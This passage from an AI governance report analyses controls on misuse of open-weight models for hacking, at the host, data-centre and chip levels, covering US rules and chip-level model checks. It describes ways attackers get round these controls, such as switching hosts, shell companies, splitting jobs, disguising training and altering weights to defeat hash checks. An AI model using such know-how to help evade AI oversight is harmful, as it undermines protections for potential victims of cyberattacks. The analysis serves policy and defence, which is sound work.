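Self-hosting defeats all these measures, but some models are harder to host than others. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device. When compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, the weights of Kimi K3 occupy about 1.4 terabytes and those of GLM-5.3 about 160 gigabytes. Kimi K3 therefore requires a group of expensive AI chips, while GLM-5.3 fits on a single well-equipped server, which a successful criminal group could afford. As capable models become smaller, controls on hosts will affect fewer of the people they are meant to stop.

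For someone without a server, using a foreign host is an easier way to avoid these controls. Switching to another host of the same model often takes little more than changing an address in the software. DeepSeek and Moonshot also sell access to their own models, and an American law would be hard to enforce against a service run from China. Routing services such as OpenRouter could exclude hosts that do not screen, which would make those hosts harder, though not impossible, to find.

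Screening also takes away some privacy and control, which draw organisations to open-weight models, according to *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026). The loss of privacy is most dangerous for security teams, because their requests describe unpatched flaws. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* warns that a thief who stole OpenAI's logs would have a map of unpatched vulnerabilities across the organisations in its programme.

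A host could reduce this risk by storing only the requests that its filter flags, about 1% of them in the hypothetical. But the flagged requests would include much of the security teams' most sensitive work, and the host would lose the fuller history it needs to recognise a slow campaign. Quickly deleting flagged requests that are cleared and encrypting the rest would help. Organisations with secret systems will still have good reason to run their own models, which a rule for hosts would allow.

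### How much use passes through hosts

Defenders of these controls can reply that most people who use large open-weight models do so through a host. This is probably true of the largest models, because renting access is cheaper for occasional users. A host shares its chips among many customers, while the owner of a private server pays for it even when it is idle.

The available figures show how popular Chinese models are with hosted customers, but not what share of all use is hosted. Chinese open-weight models have reached a 61% share among the top models on OpenRouter, but all OpenRouter traffic is hosted. Global Times' *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026) cites a Hugging Face report that counts 2 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and 151,448 models built on them. Download counts don't measure use, because one company may download the same file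 hundreds of times, while a host that downloads it once may serve a million people.

Even a reliable figure for ordinary use would be a poor guide to attackers, who have more reason than anyone to avoid a host that keeps records. Many have accepted that risk anyway. The four groups that CrowdStrike studied relied largely on Claude, although they could have downloaded an open model. Convenience and quality evidently mattered more to them than secrecy, so screening by hosts might catch attackers like these. Attackers refused by every host could still download the weights, but most would have to rent machines to run a model as large as Kimi K3.

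## Controls at the data-centre level

An attacker who runs Kimi K3 on rented machines has no inference provider to refuse a request, but still depends on a compute provider, which knows who pays and can switch the machines off. The compute provider usually can't tell which model is running or whether it is being used for an attack, so controls at this level work best when they depend on who the customer is. US law has moved towards such controls, but the main rule now in force targets Chinese companies' use of American chips, not criminals.

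### What a provider can and cannot see

A compute provider records each customer's identity and billing details, which chips they rent and for how long, and the internet addresses they log in from. It can also measure how much power the machines draw and how much data they exchange with each other and the outside world. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that these existing records cover the core information a regulator would need. But each provider has only its own records, and none can see machines that an organisation keeps on its own premises.

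Network traffic can reveal an attacker even though the provider doesn't see the prompts or answers. A machine that tries to connect to thousands of unrelated addresses in an hour, for example, may well be scanning them for weaknesses. Traffic reveals less if the attacker runs the model on one machine and contacts the victims from another.

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that compute providers act as intermediaries for regulators by securing their machines, keeping records, verifying what customers report and enforcing the rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that this also suits inference, although customer checks are harder there. Training involves a few large customers with long jobs, while inference involves huge numbers of small, often automated requests. This is a serious problem for a company that serves a model to the public, but less so for self-hosting, where the provider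 only has to identify whoever rents the machine.

The table sets out the main duties that a law could place on compute providers.

| Duty | What the provider must know | Whom it could stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify customers | Identity and ownership | Anonymous renters | Stolen accounts and shell companies |
| Report large rentals | Chips and hours | Developers training large models | Attacks are too small to report |
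| Refuse listed customers | Identity and a current list | Companies already under suspicion | New company names |
| Refuse listed models | Which model is running | Customers who use the model openly | Altered copies |
| Cut off abusers | Evidence from a victim or the police | An attacker already at work | The attacker can move |

Cutting off abusers requires the fewest new systems and procedures. A victim may find the address an attack came from in its logs and complain to the provider, which can act without knowing which model the customer was running. The attacker may then start again with another provider. Copying Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 20 minutes, so the length of the interruption depends mostly on whether the next provider checks the customer's identity.

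### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

The Commerce Department came closest to a general requirement in January 2024, with BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). This proposed rule covered US companies that rent out computing machines, a business known as infrastructure as a service. It grew out of an order President Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to make it harder for foreign hackers to use American machines.

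According to the law firm Crowell's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, each provider would have needed a customer identification programme to track every customer's identity and verify those of foreign customers. It would also have had to make sure that its foreign resellers had such a programme. Biden's October 2023 order added a duty to report certain transactions involving large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

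The identity check would have applied to a foreign criminal renting a single server, but the AI report would not, because it concerned the training of large models. A foreign attacker could still have avoided the stricter verification by posing as an American.

The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal defined the services incoherently and did not explain what an acceptable identification programme would require. It also argued that Commerce had ignored market realities about access to customer information, and should promote the industry's own anti-abuse programmes before imposing a rule. The point about information is fair, because a reseller may be the only company that knows the end user, but it is mainly a reason to place the duty on whichever company signs up the customer.

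The comment period ended on 29 April 2024. No final rule or formal withdrawal is known. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports. The identity checks are based on Trump's 2021 order, so Commerce could probably still adopt them without a new statute.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the November rule

BIS long treated renting out computing capacity as a service outside export law. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote use. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) explains that the bill covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from a different location. The bill leaves BIS to decide which items, countries and uses to restrict.

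The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). An earlier version had stalled in the Senate, and ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported on 17 November that this one had not passed there either. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank IAPS, supports the bill but argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

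Commerce then acted without the statute. Since 19 November, an interim rule has required a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre gives certain companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Russia, Iran or about 20 other places. The rule also applies to chips already in use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre that later takes on such customers needs permission even if its chips never move.

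In practice the rule forces foreign data centres to check their customers. A supplier must find out how the data centre screens its customers and who owns them, and if the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) calls such checks "effectively mandatory". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that a data centre may have to know its customers' customers, because a company in Singapore might rent machines to train or provide models for a company in China. Data centres that already supply significant computing power to the restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

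A legal challenge might overturn at least part of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advocated the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS now says its October 2023 rules already barred these rentals, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief.

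The November rule is relevant to cybersecurity mainly as a precedent. The 2024 proposal applied to US providers and their resellers, but the November rule can influence a data centre in Johor because its operator wants American chips. Commerce could use the same leverage to require identity checks on all customers. So far it asks only about connections to the restricted countries, so the rule does not address criminal groups elsewhere.

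Refusing service to listed customers has also begun to spread abroad. On 24 November Commerce put the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List over suspected diversion of chips. Malaysia then arranged for data centre operators to be told not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, as The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports. Such refusals are effective against a company with buildings and contracts, but much less so against people who can change names. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) estimates that someone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it.

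### How much computing an attack needs

A duty to report large rentals is useful against attackers only if their attacks need large rentals. An attacker running a model first needs enough memory to hold it. Kimi K3's weights come in a four-bit format, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, and so occupy about 1.4 terabytes. Eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each provide 1.536 terabytes, which is enough for the weights but leaves little room for the working memory the model also needs, so a comfortable installation would use more chips.

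Compression has already reduced this requirement. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most of its weights at 2.5 bits each, for a total of roughly 0.9 terabytes, and runs on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Such heavy compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat. At four bits per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights would fit on a single 192-gigabyte chip.

The second requirement is processing. A model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter and each token. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token. If it processed 100 million tokens during an attack, the total would be:

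2 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ operations

Biden's 2023 order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, about five million times as many. The formula omits some of the computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text, but no plausible correction would close that gap. The table compares this attack with two other jobs, including an intrusion that reads 1.4 billion tokens, as many as Vapor Panda's agents read.

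| Job | Operations | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Attack using 100 million tokens on Kimi K3 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 5 million times smaller |
| Intrusion using 1.4 billion tokens, if run on Kimi K3 | 3 × 10²⁰ | About 340,000 times smaller |
| Largest training run for a Chinese model released by October 2026 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 times smaller |

More careful accounting would not single out an attack. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers calculate each customer's use by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of active seconds and the number of chips, and report the totals twice a year. If a server with eight H200s can perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and the model achieves a tenth of that, the attack with 100 million tokens would keep the server busy for about three and a half hours. A lawful company running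 a coding assistant on the same server all day would record nearly seven times as much use. The report might also reach an auditor months after the attack.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests a threshold for inference. Providers would report customers who use more computing to run a model than its developer used to train it, unless the customer had authorisation or was a trusted party. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token and inference takes about two, so a customer would have to process about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on to reach the threshold. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so the attack would fall short of the threshold by a factor of at least 30,000.

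The November rule sets a threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, which is true for a cloud business, but a customer could run more than 90 copies of QuantTrio's version of Kimi K3, each on its own server, without reaching it.

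The same threshold is much more useful against training. Running 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, 750 of these chips would need about a year to match the largest Chinese training run in the table, and more than five years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A developer that wanted to train faster would have to rent more chips, and so would need a licensed data centre. Such thresholds can delay the next open-weight model and reveal very large inference businesses, but they cannot identify an intrusion.

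*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether providers could instead look for unusual patterns of inference, such as those produced by a long search for vulnerabilities in code. It says such searches would probably not remain unusual enough to stand out, and these figures support that view. A sudden change within one account is a better signal. If an accountancy firm that has rented one web server for years suddenly rents eight AI chips, the provider has good reason to contact it, although the same rental by an AI start-up would be routine.

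### Telling training from inference

A provider may be able to recognise the type of work on a chip without reading the customer's data. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) placed a probe on the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces, sampled 10 million times a second. The traces covered 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training was especially easy to recognise when the chip updated the model's weights.

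They also tested what happens when an operator tries to disguise training as inference, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had identified in April as a gap in the evidence. They recorded another 680 traces using four evasion strategies. A detector trained to expect evasion, but not the particular strategy being tested, still caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four strategies. This is a strong result, but for a single chip with a fast probe attached. A data centre would need a probe on every chip or have to rely on coarser measurements.

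With coarser measurements, other workloads are much easier to mistake for training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested five non-training workloads with a similar rhythm of power use, including regular bursts of inference requests. All five scored as training, because a power meter shows only how much electricity a machine uses and when. A provider that relied on this evidence would often suspend customers who were not training models.

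*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines an alternative that does not depend on examples of training. The tester records a GPU's supply current while it runs the work an operator has declared, then looks for anything on the same GPU that doesn't match. This suits an agreement in which a data centre promises to run only certain jobs. It suits ordinary cloud customers less well, because they declare nothing and change jobs all the time.

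Even a technique that perfectly distinguished training from inference would do little against hacking, because hacking with a finished model is inference, and so are most lawful uses. The technique could help enforce a limit on training. It might also reveal that a customer was fine-tuning a model, but companies do that for many harmless reasons.

### Recognising a particular model

The White House reportedly considered a cloud ban that would have applied to the developers as customers. A ban on running Kimi K3 itself would require compute providers to recognise the model on a customer's machine.

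The simplest method is to compare files. A program can reduce a file to a short fingerprint, called a hash, which is always the same for identical files. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the comparison fails for any altered copy. Many alterations are lawful. For example, NVIDIA (2026) published a version of Kimi K3 on 14 August in a different number format that suits its chips, and QuantTrio has a compressed version. Each has its own hash. A regulator could add public versions to its list of hashes, but not a version that somebody has fine-tuned in private. Exact matching would therefore mainly catch customers who run a standard copy without trying to hide it.

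A provider that could read the weights might instead measure how close they are to the originals, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. It could also compare the architecture, which is how the network is arranged. Kimi K3 has 93 layers and 896 sub-networks called experts, and it uses 16 of these experts for each token. Compression and ordinary fine-tuning do not change these numbers. A single feature would not be enough to identify the model. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one type of layer makes up almost the same share of Kimi K3 as of a Kimi model 58 times smaller. The full set of numbers is more distinctive, but it would not distinguish a bank's customer service model from a version altered for crime if both came from Kimi K3.

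Testing behaviour means asking the model a fixed set of questions and comparing its answers with those of the original. This works whatever format the file is in, but fine-tuning can change the answers, and a model distilled from Kimi K3 might resemble it without containing any of its weights. The provider would also need a way to question a model running inside the customer's private software.

All these methods reduce customers' confidentiality to some extent. A server's memory may contain patient records or a company's source code, and a tool that can search every customer's memory would be a valuable target for thieves. Some customers use confidential computing, which encrypts data even while the chip is processing it, so that the data centre's staff cannot read it. These customers would have to give up that protection or move elsewhere.

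*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how the same technology could let a customer prove a particular fact about its work without revealing code or data, with attestation to show that the report came from the chip. A bank, for example, might prove that it was running an approved model. An attacker would not volunteer proof, so a provider could enforce the ban only by refusing everyone who offered none. This would heavily burden customers whose work involves no listed model, or no AI at all.

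### Attackers who go elsewhere, and the cost to everyone else

Identity checks affect far fewer customers if some providers skip them. A customer refused by one provider can apply to another, perhaps in another country, or split a large job between several. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that such splitting makes the size of a job a poor signal when its owner wants to hide it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore recommends that providers share information so that they can add up each customer's use. Because one server is enough for an intrusion, sharing the names and payment details of customers banned for abuse would be more useful against intruders.

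Small providers may have no staff to examine passports, but they can pay a specialist company to do it, as small financial firms do. Chip suppliers can also put pressure on providers. ABP Live, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia has indicated it will not sell to customers that rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies. Nvidia could likewise make identity checks a condition of sale, but it would lose business and would have no influence over providers that bought second-hand or Chinese chips.

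An identity check doesn't stop someone using a stolen account, because the provider has already verified the real owner. Strong logins help, as does requiring a second confirmation before an account first rents AI chips. Data-centre controls don't affect a group that runs a model on its own server, which is feasible with a model as small as GLM-5.3.

The burden on lawful customers depends heavily on the duty imposed. Most companies that rent AI servers already sign contracts and give their business details, so verifying their identity adds little work. The November rule requires much more. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that data centres will have to renegotiate contracts and work out how to measure the computing power that all their restricted customers use across connected sites. Malaysia has a lot at stake, since data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment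 it approved in the first nine months of 2026.

A law could spare students and small start-ups by requiring identity checks only for rentals of servers with eight or more AI chips. That would cover most rentals for Kimi K3 but not those for GLM-5.3, which needs only one large chip. Covering both would mean checking nearly everyone who rents a powerful AI chip, even for a few hours. Providers could limit the burden by accepting one another's checks, and they would not need to look at the customer's work.

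## Controls at the chip level

An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on their own server deals with no inference provider and no compute provider, so any control after release has to act through the chip. Governments can limit who gets AI chips, as the United States has tried to do since 2022. This can slow the training of new models but does little about a model that anyone can already download. Some researchers propose chips that check a model before running it. In principle, such a check could stop even a self-hosting attacker, but somebody would have to decide which models may run, and millions of chips already in use would lack it.

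### Export controls and smuggling

The Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. CNAS explained in 2024 that the controls had to be broad because officials could not reliably tell who held a chip after export. In December 2025 the Trump administration relaxed them to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, an older chip, in return for a 25% payment to the US government, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported.

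By 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China. Congress may now make the stricter policy law. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of next-generation Blackwell chips for at least 18 months, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. An updated version would make the ban permanent, according to Lau and colleagues.

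Epoch AI estimates that, despite export controls, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing capacity, as Infobae's *Un tercio de la IA de China funcionaría con chips* (2026) reports. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, the share is probably almost half, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026).

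Inspections have not stopped advanced chips from reaching China. US prosecutors accuse employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, of using dummy servers to deceive inspectors while the real ones went to China. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* says that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave inspections to local salespeople, who have an incentive to keep the customer. The Commerce rule of November 2026 therefore also requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that the four Asian countries had been importing far more AI chips than other countries, relative to the size of their economies.

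### Finding out where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, is meant to reveal when a chip has left its approved destination. Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

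The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March is fairly mild. It does not force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off, and Commerce could waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text, which gives Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. This could be software, hardware or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that audits should be random or at very short notice so that nobody can prepare for them, and the dummy servers support this argument.

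The hardest option to evade is a ping. A server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a private key that no other chip has. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ (300 km per millisecond × round-trip time) / 2

If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there, but a chip in neighbouring Johor could easily reply in time. The method gives only a rough location and does not show what the chip is doing.

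A slow reply does not prove where a chip is, because the network may be congested. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report on a 2024 workshop of security and policy researchers, suggests that a regulator could assume a chip is in a prohibited location whenever the timing does not rule that out. That would catch smugglers who delay their replies, but it could cause trouble for honest owners with poor connections. The check fails if an owner can copy the chip's private key to another chip in an approved location. Some secure data centres have no outside connection, so they would need inspections instead.

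The chip industry argued in March that tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, replied that prototypes already worked on Nvidia's H100. It also called the trade associations' position circular, because they wanted proof that tracking worked worldwide before anyone had to deploy it. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

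Nvidia itself has since undermined the industry's objection. On 30 November it said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software lets Nvidia verify chips' identity and location during government inspections. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, and Nvidia has not said what happens to customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

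The Act would show where chips are but would not disable them (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026), so a chip found in the wrong country would keep working.

### Slower training, undiminished attacks

These measures matter more for training than for hacking. If enforcement had stopped 99% of the smuggled chips, 6,600 would have got through instead of 660,000. With every chip working on a single training run of 10²⁶ operations, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, the run would take about seven months instead of two days. A hundredfold cut in chips makes training about a hundred times slower, though neither time is a forecast, because developers never devote all their chips to one run.

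The same cut would barely affect an attacker. The remaining chips would fill 825 eight-chip servers, any one of which could run GLM-5.3. Most criminals would not need a smuggled chip, because they can legally buy or rent one in countries that face no restrictions.

Chip controls can therefore help defenders only by delaying or weakening later models, which suits Amodei's aim of keeping China behind better than the fight against ordinary cybercrime. The delay is also uncertain. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that DeepSeek produced its R1 model in January 2025 under severe export restrictions. But DeepSeek might have done so sooner with more chips.

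### From a built-in key to a refusal

To stop someone running a published model, the chip itself would have to check the model. This would take five steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a private key into each chip, where the owner cannot read it. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that a signed message came from that chip.
2. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, the basic software that controls it. It does not start if someone has altered the firmware.
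3. Through attestation, the chip lets an outsider confirm that the software responsible for the later checks is still in place.
4. Before loading a model, the firmware calculates a hash of the weights. It then looks for an approving body's signature on that exact hash.
5. If there is no valid signature, or the owner's licence to use the chip has run out, the chip stops or runs slowly.

In the fourth step, the approving body publishes a signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *H*(*W*)), where *W* is the weights, *H* is the hash function and *k* is the body's secret key. The chip holds the corresponding public key, so it can verify *s* but cannot produce new signatures. Changing one weight changes *H*(*W*), so the old signature is no longer valid.

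The licence in the fifth step can work without an internet connection. It is a small signed file that permits a certain amount of computation, which a meter on the chip counts, for example in clock cycles. According to the workshop report, the signature stops owners from writing their own licences, a device number stops them from using one licence on several chips, and a rising serial number stops them from reusing an old one.

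Companies already sell products that use parts of this process. An iPhone runs only authorised applications, Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and Intel sells licences that unlock features of some processors. These products protect a company's business or a customer's security, so the owner usually has little reason to attack them. Owners would have more reason to attack a chip that restricts how they use it.

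In 2024, OpenAI proposed encrypting a model's weights so that only particular GPUs could decrypt them, which would make a stolen file useless. Encryption would not restrict a model whose developer has already published the weights unencrypted, because any ordinary chip can run them. To police open weights, governments would have to build the restriction into every suitable chip instead of the file.

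### How ready the mechanisms are

The workshop report examines four mechanisms, none of which is ready to withstand a skilled chip owner who tries to defeat it. The table adds what each mechanism could do against an attacker who has a published model.

| Mechanism | What exists | How it could fail | Effect on a self-hosting attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed reports of a chip's work | Many chips already measure their activity, and some can sign reports | Owners falsify the measurements or split the work | None, unless a report leads to a refusal |
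| Limits on connecting chips | The H100 can encrypt its link to the host computer; links between chips would probably need new hardware | A few compromised machines connect separate groups | None, because one server is enough |
| Location checks | Prototypes and Nvidia's software | Someone copies a chip's key | None in a permitted country |
| Operating licences | Verified start-up and some paid licences | Owners tamper with the meter or the slowdown | Could stop an owner who cannot get a licence |

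The report adopts a three-level scale of opponents. The mildest spend little and fear discovery, more serious ones spend heavily but still want to avoid being caught, and the most dangerous spend heavily and don't care who finds out. A criminal group with a server in a private building doesn't fit the scale neatly, because it has less money than a state but won't be restrained by fear of discovery when no inspector is likely to visit. CNAS warns that commercial mechanisms of this kind are not normally built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

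Someone who opens a chip and disables its meter changes only that chip, whereas someone who removes a model's refusals can publish the modified model for everyone. Hardware loses this advantage over model safeguards if the weakness is in the firmware, because others can then repeat the attack with software alone.

### Certificates for models

A 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, applies these ideas to open-weight models. A GPU would load a model only if it came with a certificate that it met a safety standard. The post compares this to the certificates that let a browser open an encrypted connection to a website. It suggests putting the check in CUDA, Nvidia's closed software for programming its GPUs, because new GPUs tend to work only with recent versions of CUDA.

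A website's certificate confirms which domain the browser has reached, which a computer can easily verify. It doesn't show that the owner is honest, and criminals obtain certificates for fraudulent sites. The main difficulty in applying the same approach to models is that nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model is safe, which the post acknowledges.

It therefore proposes that the GPU check whether a model's weights have been altered since the developer published them, and reject them if they have. This assumes that most developers build in decent safeguards, which is doubtful for hacking. The original GLM-5.2 did not refuse CAISI's exploit-writing tasks, so certifying it would approve a model that already helps attackers.

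To protect researchers and hobbyists, the post proposes applying the rule only to models above a certain level of danger. But a chip cannot measure how dangerous an unknown file is before running it. It would have to use something it can measure, such as size, and then block every large model without a certificate, including harmless ones.

A check in CUDA would also miss GPUs whose owners keep an older version. A commenter on the post prefers a check in the chip itself, as on an iPhone, but warns that Nvidia's protections have been tested much less than Apple's. The post's writer has built a prototype on an AMD processor and thinks the harder questions are economic, above all why Nvidia would restrict what its customers can run.

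### Banned models or approved models

An authority could give chips a list of models to reject or a list of models to accept. A list of banned models is easy to implement and doesn't affect most users, but it would miss altered copies, as file matching does in a data centre. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently in several countries. The authority would therefore always be adding versions after people had begun to use them.

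A list of approved models closes that gap because an unknown file does not run, but it burdens everyone who alters a model for a good reason. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes. Examining each for an hour would take 1,000 people a year. The authority could remove most of that work by exempting small models. It could also sign files automatically, but an automatic signature would show only that someone had requested it.

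Training is a deeper problem for the approved list because it changes the weights at every step. A chip that refused all unsigned weights could not train or fine-tune anything. Each training step also involves running the model, so if the chip made an exception for training, its owner could use it to run an unapproved model. The authority would have to license particular machines for training and trust their owners, much as Commerce now licenses data centres.

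| | List of banned models | List of approved models |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown model | Runs | Does not run |
| Altered copy of a listed model | Runs | Does not run until the authority signs it |
| Work for the authority | Finding dangerous versions | Examining every permitted version |
| Burden on researchers and small developers | Slight | Heavy |
| What an attacker needs | A slightly different file | A chip without the check, or a stolen signing key |

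The authority could instead certify developers, as Apple does for iPhone apps. A university would receive its own signing key and use it to approve each new version of a model the same day. If someone used the key to sign a model for criminals, the authority could cancel the key. This would be far less burdensome, but the authority would be checking who signed a model instead of testing the model itself. The cancellation would not reach an offline chip until its owner installed an update or needed a new licence.

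### Why a chip cannot judge a request

Even a chip that runs only approved models cannot distinguish attackers from defenders. Software converts a request into numbers before it reaches the chip, which multiplies them by the model's weights and returns more numbers. If a maintainer and an intruder ask the same model to find flaws in the same program, the chip performs the same arithmetic for each. An inference provider would at least know that the requests came from different accounts.

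An approved package could include a classifier that reads the text, with attestation to show that nobody has removed it. This is the most promising way to make a chip-level control selective, but it would lack most of the advantages a host has. An attacker on a private machine could keep trying new wordings without anyone noticing the pattern or closing an account, and a defender whose work the classifier wrongly blocked would have no one to appeal to.

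Metering does not help either. An attack can use less computation than an ordinary company's coding assistant uses in a day, so a limit low enough to prevent the attack would also stop the assistant.

### Logs, single copies and check-ins

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues for hardware controls instead of restrictions on open weights. Poorer countries often cannot train a large model, so published weights are one of the few ways they can get an AI system they control. Gomes argues that restrictions drive users to foreign services and unsupervised machines, while controls in the chips would let the weights circulate.

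The proposal builds on FlexHEG, a design that would put a tamper-proof enclosure around an AI chip and a second processor that enforces rules. Gomes suggests three initial rules. Chips would keep signed records of training runs above a certain size. The most capable models would run only as registered copies on attested hardware. Chips would also have to check in periodically, and any that missed a deadline would lose some functions but would not shut down.

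The record of training runs would help verify an agreement between countries, but it would miss the changes that matter most for misuse, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little computation, as Gomes's own paper stresses. Check-ins would reveal missing chips but not what a criminal did with a chip that checked in on time.

Requiring registered copies would do the most to limit attackers, but it is hard to reconcile with open weights, which are published so that people can copy them without permission. Under a registration rule, the weights would not run on governed chips until their holder had registered. This comes close to the licensing that Gomes wants to avoid, and the weights would still run on any other chip. According to the paper, its rules would not restrict how people deploy models. If so, they would provide useful records but would not block an attack.

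Running large models on protected hardware is also difficult in practice. Most protected computing has so far relied on CPUs, and in tests that Gomes cites, GPUs were about 12 times faster on average. Nvidia's newer GPUs offer similar protection, but large models run across several chips, and the connections between them need protection too.

### Old chips and Chinese chips

There is no published count of the AI chips that lack these features, but the scale can be roughly estimated. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's capacity, China had about 2 million at the end of 2025. Gomes cites Epoch AI data that give China about 15% of the performance of the world's GPU clusters, which would put the world total at roughly 13 million H100-equivalents. The two estimates measure slightly different things, so this total could be wrong by several million. Nvidia's tracking software covers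 perhaps 1% or 2% of that total and doesn't check models.

These chips will remain in use for years. Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of servers over five or six years, and the servers can keep working after that. Manufacturers would also need time to design the new features before companies could start replacing the chips.

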